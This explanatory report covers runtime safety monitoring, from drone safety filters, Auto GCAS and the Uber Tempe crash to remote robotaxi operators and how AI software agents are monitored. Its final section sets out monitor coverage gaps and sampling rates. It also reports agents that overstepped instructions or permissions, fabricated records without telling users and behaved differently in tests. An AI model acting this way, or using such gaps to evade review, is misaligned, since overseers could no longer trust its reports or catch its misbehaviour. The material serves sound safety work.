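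The assumption of constant speed is the least safe, because the advanced controller is the part nobody has verified. Stopping from 6 metres a second in 6 metres means braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the controller instead accelerates at that rate for half a second, the drone covers 3.4 metres, reaches 7.5 metres a second and needs another 9.4 metres to stop, for a total of nearly 13 metres even in still air. Engineers therefore have to cap the drone's speed or plan for the worst command the controller could issue before the next check. Each allowance makes the switch act earlier, which slows the drone somewhat.

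### Fallbacks and ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. It describes a runtime assurance design much like Simplex. Developers have to assure the monitor, the switch, the fallbacks and the data they rely on to a level that matches the danger. They also have to show that the switch acts early enough for the recovery to work.

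The taxiing system that He and colleagues built around the R2U2 monitor takes its structure from this standard. The monitor receives the neural network's outputs and high-integrity data from other sources, such as pilot input or redundant sensor readings. He and colleagues leave refining the design for certification to future work.

The fallbacks include stopping the aircraft and dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning could keep the aircraft moving if an insect briefly covered the camera lens, but only for a limited time. At 5 metres a second, a heading error of 1 degree moves the aircraft sideways by about 9 centimetres every second, or 2 metres in 23 seconds. The system would then need a second fallback.

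A fallback must also work despite the fault that triggered it. An aircraft can fly home by satellite navigation if its camera becomes unreliable, but not if its satellite receiver has failed.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's entire command, even when only part of it is dangerous. The safety filter described earlier can make a smaller change. It issues the command *u*<sub>act</sub> that is closest to the proposed command *u*<sub>des</sub> while still satisfying the safety condition. To find it, the filter minimises ‖*u*<sub>act</sub> − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², the squared size of the change.

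For the drone, the condition could be that its speed towards the boundary, in metres per second, never exceeds half its distance from the boundary in metres. The limit is then 10 metres per second at 20 metres and 4 at 8 metres. Suppose the drone is 8 metres away and the controller proposes 6 metres per second towards the boundary and 3 along it. The filter reduces the 6 to 4 and leaves the 3 unchanged, so the drone continues its task while it slows its approach. A condition like this, which limits how fast a margin can shrink in proportion to how much of it is left, is an example of a control barrier function.

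The condition must allow for the machine's physical limits. With the factor of one half, a drone that arrives at 12 metres with a speed of 6 metres per second must begin braking at 0.5 × 6 = 3 metres per second squared, which is its limit, and can brake more gently after that. With a factor of 1, the filter would let it continue at full speed until 6 metres and then require 6 metres per second squared, which the drone can't achieve.

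Sometimes no command satisfies every rule. If another drone approaches from behind at 5 metres a second, one rule may require the drone in front to move forward at 5 metres a second or more, while the boundary rule allows only 4. The filter then needs an escape manoeuvre, such as climbing, or a priority between the rules set in advance.

A filter can also work so smoothly that nobody notices the controller getting worse. If the filter corrected one command in a thousand last month and corrects one in fifty now, the drone may still fly safely, but something has changed. The rate and size of the corrections are useful early warning signs.

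### Handing control back

A drone hovering 3 metres from the boundary needs no distance to stop, so it would pass a simple safety check. But if the monitor returns control at that moment, the advanced controller may fly straight for the boundary again, and control will keep switching back and forth.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to the advanced controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. The fallback might fly the drone to 20 metres from the boundary, then wait until every check has passed for 5 seconds. Meanwhile the monitor can examine the commands the advanced controller would issue. Some controllers add up past errors to correct them, and may build up a large correction while disconnected. Engineers have to reset such a controller before reconnecting it, or the drone may lurch.

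Readings can improve briefly while the cause of an alarm remains. A dirty lens, for example, may give a clear image for a few seconds when the light changes, so the robot should return to full speed only after someone has cleaned the lens or an independent sensor has confirmed the camera's readings. After repeated alarms, a person should decide whether to resume. The fallback should keep control until that person has had time to understand the situation and has accepted control.

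### Automatic ground collision avoidance

US fighter aircraft carry a runtime assurance system in which the main controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who lose consciousness or don't notice that they are flying towards the ground. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from an on-board elevation map. According to *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an article from the US military news service DVIDS, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times normal gravity) until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

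The timing is similar to the drone's. A jet in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g to curve its path upwards, which gives a radius of 200² / (4 × 9.8), or about 1,020 metres. The jet then loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres, while levelling out. If it first needs one second to roll upright, the recovery has to start about 240 metres above the ground.

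Starting two seconds earlier would add 200 metres to the safety margin, but it would also interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighters, therefore states that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and its *Auto GCAS* describes the manoeuvre as coming at the last instant, with the pilot able to override it. Pilots check before take-off that the system is on, so one who found it a nuisance might be tempted to leave it off.

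In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over the south-western United States. He woke to hear his instructor calling "recover" on the radio, saw the ground approaching and began to pull up. By then, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over and rolled the aircraft upright.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives a higher count than this official one, at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch said "at least" that many had been saved when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения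 с землей* (2026) reported the news on 2 December. The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The counts can differ because a "save" depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that for the F-22, another fighter with a version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one. The totals also don't include unnecessary activations, so they show that the system has worked but not how often it has interfered.

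### The Tempe crash

Uber made a different choice about false alarms in its test vehicles. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

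| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched its classification between "other" and "vehicle" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
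| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected her early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path and often treated her as stationary. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

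A monitor can detect classifications that change over time, as these did. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. A monitor that braked when classifications were unstable might therefore have prevented the crash, although it would also have braked for some harmless objects.

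Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than its braking limits allowed. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Sudden braking can be dangerous in traffic. In roughly the previous 18 months, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test vehicles in 25 of 37 recorded crashes and incidents, though that count doesn't show whether unnecessary braking caused any of them.

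Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but it acts while the recovery can still succeed. Uber's system waited one second no matter how close the obstacle was, and it started waiting only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. Auto GCAS has the easier task, though, because hills don't move and the aircraft carries a map of them.

When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared then would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h, so removing the one-second wait would not have been enough. After the wait, the software was designed not to brake fully if that would only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. Uber changed this after the crash.

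The operator was meant to take over in such emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Video shows her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked afterwards. She had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

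The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A person who must watch a mostly reliable machine for hours is a weak fallback unless something checks that they are watching.

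The car had another fallback, Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switched off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The car therefore lacked the switch that a Simplex design requires. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving.

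## How much does monitoring slow an autonomous system?

Uber's software delayed braking for a second in case the alarm was false, during which the car covered about 18 of the 22 metres between it and the pedestrian. Delay limits how fast a machine can safely travel, and monitoring also slows it in other ways. The monitor uses computing time and often needs several readings to complete a check. Engineers set its limits cautiously, so the machine sometimes slows down unnecessarily. The machine also has to wait if a person must approve its next step.

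A monitoring check may take a few milliseconds to compute, while a remote operator takes seconds, and sometimes minutes, to answer.

### The speed limit set by delay

Suppose a car can detect an obstacle at a distance *R*. A time *t* passes between the obstacle coming into range and the brakes taking hold, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*. At a speed *v*, it travels *vt* during the delay and another *v*²/2*a* while braking. To stop in time, it needs

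*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *R*.

Solving for the speed gives a maximum of *v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*. With 60 metres of range, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the maximum is 24 metres a second (86 km/h). The car covers 12 metres during the delay and 48 while braking. The table gives the maximum for other delays, and for a car that can detect obstacles only within 20 metres.

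| Delay | Top speed with 60 m of range | Top speed with 20 m of range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 24.0 m/s | 12.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 21.5 m/s | 10.6 m/s |
| 2 s | 17.4 m/s | 7.6 m/s |
| 5 s | 10.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s |
| 10 s | 5.7 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

A one-second delay lowers the car's top speed by 20% with the longer range and by almost a third with the shorter one, so a slow monitor reduces the car's speed by a larger share in fog.

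Monitoring delay hardly limits a delivery robot on the pavement. If the robot detects a parked bicycle 10 metres ahead, it has about 6 seconds to run checks before it has to brake.

### Computing time and confirmation

A monitor's computations usually slow the system very little. In the example with 60 metres of range and a 0.5-second delay, a check that adds 5 milliseconds lowers the top speed by less than 0.03 metres a second. The computer runs ten control cycles a second, so if the extra work makes it miss one, the delay grows by 0.1 seconds and the top speed falls by about 0.5 metres a second.

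Occasional late responses are more dangerous, as a test with a simulated drone showed. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for building Simplex systems, here with a fast main controller and a slower fallback. The drone crashed 34 times in 104 hours of simulated flight. Each time, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback program in time for the drone to recover. The team believes a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but left that for future work.

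Confirming a bad reading usually takes longer than computing it. Requiring three bad readings in a row, at ten checks a second, can add 0.3 seconds to the delay, including up to 0.1 seconds of waiting for the first reading. This lowers the car's top speed from 24 to 22.5 metres a second.

That calculation assumes that the sensor detects the problem every time. If each reading has an independent 70% chance of detecting it, the monitor needs 6.4 readings on average to get three detections in a row, which takes about 0.6 seconds. A rule that requires detections in any three of the last five readings is faster because one miss doesn't restart the count, but noise triggers it more often.

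A less accurate detector can let a robot move faster than a more accurate one would, if it processes images quickly enough. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024) presents a small neural network that estimates motion in camera images for tiny robots, at 100 images a second. The paper computes the total delay as the number of images the robot needs for a reliable detection, multiplied by the processing time per image, plus the time the robot takes to respond. If a network detects an obstacle in 70% of images and takes 10 milliseconds per image, four images give a 99% chance of at least one detection and take 40 milliseconds. A network that detects the obstacle in 90% of images but takes 100 milliseconds per image needs two images for the same chance, which take 200 milliseconds.

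The paper uses this method to calculate that a network with a 70% detection rate allows a theoretical top speed of about 16 metres a second, compared with about 9 for a slower alternative. Repeated images help only if the misses are independent, but a network that can't detect a thin wire in one image will probably miss it in the next four.

### Drones that dodge

A drone often has no need to brake for an obstacle, because it can move sideways. Falanga and colleagues (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, worked out how sensing delay limits the speed of a drone that keeps its forward speed and dodges. If it has to move sideways by a distance *s* and come to rest there, it accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half, which takes 2√(*s*/*a*) seconds. The drone reaches an obstacle at distance *R* after *R*/*v* seconds, so its top speed is

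*v* = *R* / (*t* + 2√(*s*/*a*)).

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, use this formula to compare the cameras that Falanga and colleagues studied. For a range of 2 metres, a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared and a dodge of 0.8 metres, the results are:

| Sensor | Delay | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
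| Single camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s |
| Stereo camera | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s |

An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of recording whole images. It cuts the sensing delay by almost three quarters but raises the top speed by only 3%, because the dodge alone takes 0.57 seconds. Sensing delay matters more for an extremely agile drone. If the drone can accelerate at 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times gravity, the same change raises the top speed from 13.1 to 15.0 metres a second.

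*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the formula to include the time a drone needs to tilt, since a quadrotor can't accelerate sideways until it has tilted its rotors in that direction. If tilting took 0.1 seconds, the speed limit with the event camera would fall from 3.49 to 2.97 metres a second, a much larger difference than the one between the cameras' limits.

Mandaokar and Rinner also object that the original formula allows slightly too high a speed. It lets the drone finish its dodge as it passes the obstacle's centre, when the two may already have come too close. They require the drone to finish before the obstacle comes within the safety distance. With the values in the table and a total delay of 15 milliseconds, this lowers the top speed from 3.44 to 2.9 metres a second. If the obstacle is also moving towards the drone, its speed must be subtracted from that figure.

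They then measured the delays on a real quadrotor with a radar and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Processing each radar frame took about 14 milliseconds. The median time between the first estimate of an obstacle's path and the decision to dodge was 61 milliseconds, and the dodge itself took 0.33 seconds. If the processing took no time, the drone would finish its dodge only 3% sooner. The researchers conclude that the safe speed depends mainly on detection range, the quality of speed estimates and agility.

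The drone avoided a thrown ball in all 20 tethered flights indoors and all 39 manoeuvres outdoors, while hovering or flying at up to 5 metres a second. With no failures in 59 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 5% at 95% confidence.

### Caution built into the limits

Engineers usually put cautious values into the braking formula rather than their best estimates. If a car usually detects obstacles at 60 metres, they may assume 50 to allow for a dirty sensor. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, they may assume 4 to allow for rain. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the first assumption lowers the top speed from 24 to 21.7 metres per second, and the second lowers it to 20. Together they lower it to 18.1, as much as adding 1.3 seconds of delay would. On a dry day with a clean sensor, a team could gain far more speed by safely relaxing these assumptions than by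 making the monitor compute faster.

Checking less often also requires a wider safety margin. SOTER's monitor switches to the fallback if the drone could hit something within the next two checking periods. In an example from Desai and colleagues, the period is 150 milliseconds, so the monitor has to cover the next 0.3 seconds. At 4 metres a second, roughly the average speed in their long simulation, the drone travels 1.2 metres in that time. In a gap 10 metres wide between two buildings, this leaves a strip of 7.6 metres in which the fast controller can fly. With a period of half a second, the monitor would have to cover the next second, in which the drone travels 4 metres, and the strip would shrink to 2 metres.

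Simpler calculations can have the same effect. SOTER's battery monitor determines when the drone must land from the charge a landing will use. That charge depends on the drone's height, but Desai and colleagues always use the figure for the maximum height because they can calculate it before the flight. If a landing takes 5% of the battery from the maximum height and 1% from the drone's usual height, a drone landing from its usual height will have 4% of its battery left. That is enough for more than a minute of flight if a full battery lasts half an hour.

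### Time spent in the fallback

An overly cautious limit also triggers needless switches to a slower fallback. If a car normally travels at 20 metres a second but spends 10% of its time in a fallback at 5, its average speed is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 metres a second. A 10-kilometre trip takes 541 seconds instead of 500.

The loss is much greater if the fallback covers 10% of the distance. The car then needs 450 seconds for the first 9 kilometres and 200 seconds for the last one, so it averages 15.4 metres a second. An operator who reads that a fallback was active "10% of the time" should therefore not assume that it covered 10% of the route.

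Desai and colleagues measured how much SOTER slowed a drone and how often its monitor intervened. On a short obstacle course, the drone took 10 seconds with the fast controller alone, which sometimes caused collisions, 14 with the monitor, and 24 with the slower fallback controller alone. If each controller kept to its own average speed, the fallback must have been in control for about half of the 14 seconds. In a 104-hour simulation, the monitor handed control to the fallback 109 times, about once an hour, and the fast controller was in control more than 96% of the time. At the same ratio of speeds, using the fallback 4% of the time would reduce average speed by little more than 2%.

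This monitor therefore slowed the drone by about 2% to 29%, depending on how much of the route ran close to obstacles. A single figure for a monitor's slowdown is of little use without a description of the route.

### Checking before an action or during it

A blocking check delays every action, including the good ones, because the machine must wait for approval before it acts. A parallel check runs while the machine is acting, and stops or reverses the action if it finds a problem. This adds almost no delay when the action is fine, but the machine has to undo some bad actions.

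Suppose a check takes half a second and 2% of a robot's actions are bad. Blocking each action until the check finishes adds half a second per action. Running the check in parallel adds time only when the robot has to undo a bad action. If undoing one takes 10 seconds, for example to drive back after a wrong turn, the average delay is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 seconds per action, so the parallel check is faster. If undoing takes a minute, the average delay is 1.2 seconds and blocking is faster. The two methods are equally fast when undoing takes 25 seconds.

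If an action is irreversible, this calculation doesn't apply and the check has to come first. A delivery robot can't recover groceries after unlocking its lid for a stranger, though it can return from a wrong street. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point about irreversible physical harm. It also applies to software agents when they delete files or send messages.

Many actions are reversible for a while, so engineers can combine the two approaches. Suppose the delivery robot starts checking the crossing 6 metres before the kerb. It needs 0.75 metres to stop, so at 1.5 metres a second the check can run for 3.5 seconds without slowing the robot. If the check has not finished by then, the robot has to brake and wait.

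In the fastest control loops, a check that blocks commands must be very short. Ali and colleagues put stabilising a machine on a timescale of milliseconds and supervising its safety on a timescale of seconds. A safety filter can check every command because it finishes within one control cycle. A drone would fall if the commands that keep it level had to wait a second for a check. SOTER avoids this delay by running its monitor alongside both controllers and choosing at regular intervals which controller's commands reach the motors. No command waits for a check, but the drone has to keep extra distance from obstacles.

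### Waiting for a remote operator

People are by far the slowest part of the monitoring loop. If a car with a detection range of 60 metres had to wait 5 seconds for a person's decision before it braked, its top speed would be 10.2 metres a second (37 km/h). With a 10-second wait, its top speed would be 5.7 metres a second (21 km/h).

Even long-range detection leaves a person little time to react. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that detects other aircraft and steers a drone away from them. It can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger winged drone at 525 metres. In the paper's head-on encounters, this leaves 14.4 seconds for the six-rotor drone but only 13.1 seconds for the winged one, because it approaches twice as fast.

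Robotaxi companies therefore leave urgent decisions to the car. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously watch any vehicle. They respond when a car sends a question, and the car can reject their advice. Only a special US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey.

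Markey's office asked seven companies how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The table shows what the others reported, with a dash where the report gives no number.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
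| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard on how much delay is acceptable when staff only give advice. Half a second hardly matters for a car that has already stopped, but a car moving at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) travels another 6.7 metres during a half-second round trip to an operator abroad, before counting the time the operator needs to think. Waymo told Congress that its staff respond within seconds, so the person accounts for most of the wait.

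If the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies have the car pull over. This is a sensible fallback, but Markey's office points out that the car must then find a safe place to stop without help.

A person's answer can also be wrong. The report describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. Waiting for the operator delayed the car and led to an illegal manoeuvre.

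### How many cars one person can help

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony AI, have 40 and 20 cars per operator. WeRide had 10 a year earlier. The ratio depends heavily on location. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three cars. Chinese regulators long required about the same ratio but have since relaxed the rule, according to the website Human Progress.

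Waymo's ratio overstates the number of moving cars per person on duty, because not every car is on the road at once. The fleet drove just over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars were moving at any time, or about 23 for each person on duty.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how long a car waits, because that depends on how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often they do. If each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,600 moving cars each request help once an hour, there are only about 27 requests a minute, and almost no car has to wait.

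But cars in the same city often run into trouble for the same reason. If 1,000 of them asked for help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross junctions without working lights but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" of requests and a backlog, and that cars blocked traffic while they waited. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the requests overwhelmed the system and left groups of cars motionless at junctions.

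A company could hire enough people for the worst hour of the year, but most of them would be idle the rest of the time. It could also let the cars decide for themselves at dark junctions when the queue is long. That would shorten the wait, but it would remove a check just when conditions are unusual. A better option is to have cars avoid the affected streets as soon as the first few report the same problem.

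Senator Edward J. Markey announced in March 2026 that he was preparing a law on remote operators (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It would set standards for network delay, staff location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their remote operations. Reports on how often cars send requests for help and how long they wait would be more useful than reports on staffing ratios.

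### When monitoring makes a system faster

All these slowdowns are measured against a machine running at full speed without a monitor, which often isn't an option because nobody would accept the risk. SOTER's monitored drone took 40% longer to complete the course than the fast controller alone, but the fast controller alone collided with obstacles. Without a monitor, a cautious operator would have had to use the fallback controller for the whole trip. The trip took 24 seconds that way and 14 with the monitor.

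On this view, even a poor monitor can let a system run faster than it would using only its fallback. If false alarms kept the car from the earlier example in its fallback half the time, it would still average 12.5 metres a second instead of 5.

The argument holds only if the monitored system is safe enough to use, and SOTER's long simulation casts some doubt on that. The drone crashed 34 times in 104 hours, or about once every three hours, which no operator would accept. Desai and colleagues give no crash count for the fast controller alone over the same hours, so their results don't show how much safer the monitor made the drone. The gain in speed is useful only if the late responses can be fixed.

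Monitoring can also replace a fixed, cautious assumption with a live measurement. A car that is always limited to a speed that is safe on wet roads must keep to 20 metres a second. If a monitor detects that the road is dry, the car can travel at 24 metres a second and save 83 seconds on a 10-kilometre trip. But if the monitor misclassifies a wet road as dry, the car needs 84 metres to stop, and it will hit an obstacle 60 metres ahead at about 50 km/h.

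## How are AI software agents monitored while they work?

An AI software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers received wrong invoices. The agent might read the billing code, search the customer database, edit a file, run a test and email the accounts department, taking one action every 2 seconds.

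This agent can go from harmless to harmful in one action, for instance by deleting the customer database just after searching it. A car 60 metres from an obstacle has to cover that distance before hitting it, so its safety margin shrinks over time and a monitor can warn early. A monitor for the agent has no distance or speed to measure. An engineer can still write the rule "never delete a customer record", but a robustness value gives no early warning because the agent doesn't get gradually closer to breaking the rule.

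The tasks are also open-ended, so nobody can list every sensible way to repair the invoices. Whether an action is acceptable may depend on what an instruction meant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well and disabled them.

The agent does harm through files, accounts and messages. A backup can restore a deleted file, but the shop can't recall an email containing its customers' addresses. The damage may also occur on another company's computers, where the shop has no monitor.

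### What a monitor can record

Nearly everything an agent does leaves a digital record, so its operator usually has more complete data than a robot's operator.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and messages | The task and its limits | Instructions can be ambiguous |
| Tool calls and their outputs | The commands the agent issued and the results | The purpose may be unclear |
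| Permissions | Whether the agent was allowed to use an account or file | A permitted action can still be harmful |
| Network activity | Contact with outside computers | It rarely shows why the contact took place |
| Written reasoning | The plan behind an action | It may be incomplete |
| Internal activations (the numbers computed inside the model) | Patterns linked to known kinds of misbehaviour | People can't read them directly |

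Network logs are especially useful because separate equipment can produce them. If the agent describes a purely local test but the network log shows a connection to an outside server, the conflict is good evidence that something is wrong, like a disagreement between a radar and a camera.

Written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is text the model produces while working out its next step. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this text did better in practical settings than monitors with access only to the actions. For example, a request for the whole customer table might be part of the invoice repair or the first step towards copying the data elsewhere, and the reasoning may show which. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, acknowledges that monitoring written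 reasoning lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

These records help only if they reach the monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents received the full conversation, including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and that OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested the company's monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports their finding that, between May and July, about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed. The two percentages may not refer to the same traffic, but the gap between them is a good reason for outsiders to check a company's coverage figures. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they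 found.

### Metrics for an agent

Task success is the most obvious metric, but the agent's own report is a poor measure of it. Suppose the shop's agent reports that it completed 180 of 200 tasks in a week, but tests and spot checks confirm only 170, so the success rate is 85% rather than 90%. The ten unconfirmed tasks should be tracked separately, because an agent that wrongly reports success is more dangerous than one that reports failure. OpenAI's automated audits have found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user, and a simple count of completed tasks would have included these cases as successes.

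Out-of-scope actions fall outside the task or the agent's permissions. A program can count refused requests for files or accounts, but recognising a permitted action that has nothing to do with the task requires judgement, usually from another language model or a person. OpenAI tests for several kinds of out-of-scope action, including bypassing an explicit refusal, exposing sensitive data and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

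Even if out-of-scope actions are rare, the chance of at least one grows over a session. If one action in 10,000 is out of scope and the actions are independent, about 4.4% of sessions with 450 actions will contain at least one.

Retries are a weaker signal, because a rise from an average of 3 per task to 12 may mean that a database is slow or that the agent is stuck. The monitor should count retries after a refusal separately from retries after a timeout, since a second request for a file the agent has no permission to open is more worrying than a second attempt to load a slow page.

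The number of human interventions also needs to be compared with the number of sessions examined. If staff stopped the agent six times last week and three times this week, but examined half as many sessions this week, the rate per examined session is unchanged, and the lower count is not evidence that the agent improved.

OpenAI tracks how many flags its monitors raise during training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. These counts are difficult to compare across models because the models' tasks differ, so the company also gives different models the same recorded conversations to continue, while another language model simulates the tools' replies. An unrealistic reply can reveal that the situation is artificial and change how the model behaves. In one OpenAI study, some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable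 tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often each would misbehave.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer system for monitoring the company's agents. The first layer uses little enough computing to run on a great deal of activity, and each later layer uses more computing on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each layer does.

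Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns inside the model. They run on every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the next layer, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

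If the probes flagged 1% of all activity, the next layer would have to review that 1% and a random 5% of the rest, or about 6% of all activity. But if the probes can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, each instance has only a 5% chance of being reviewed. It takes 59 independent instances to make it 95% likely that the next layer reviews at least one. Random sampling can therefore reveal misbehaviour that recurs across many sessions, but it will probably miss a single serious event.

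Anthropic, another AI company, samples only 0.2% of one part of its internal traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, reaching the same 95% would take about 1,500 instances. This traffic included the incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed real systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to this reviewer, as do reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) for the most advanced models.

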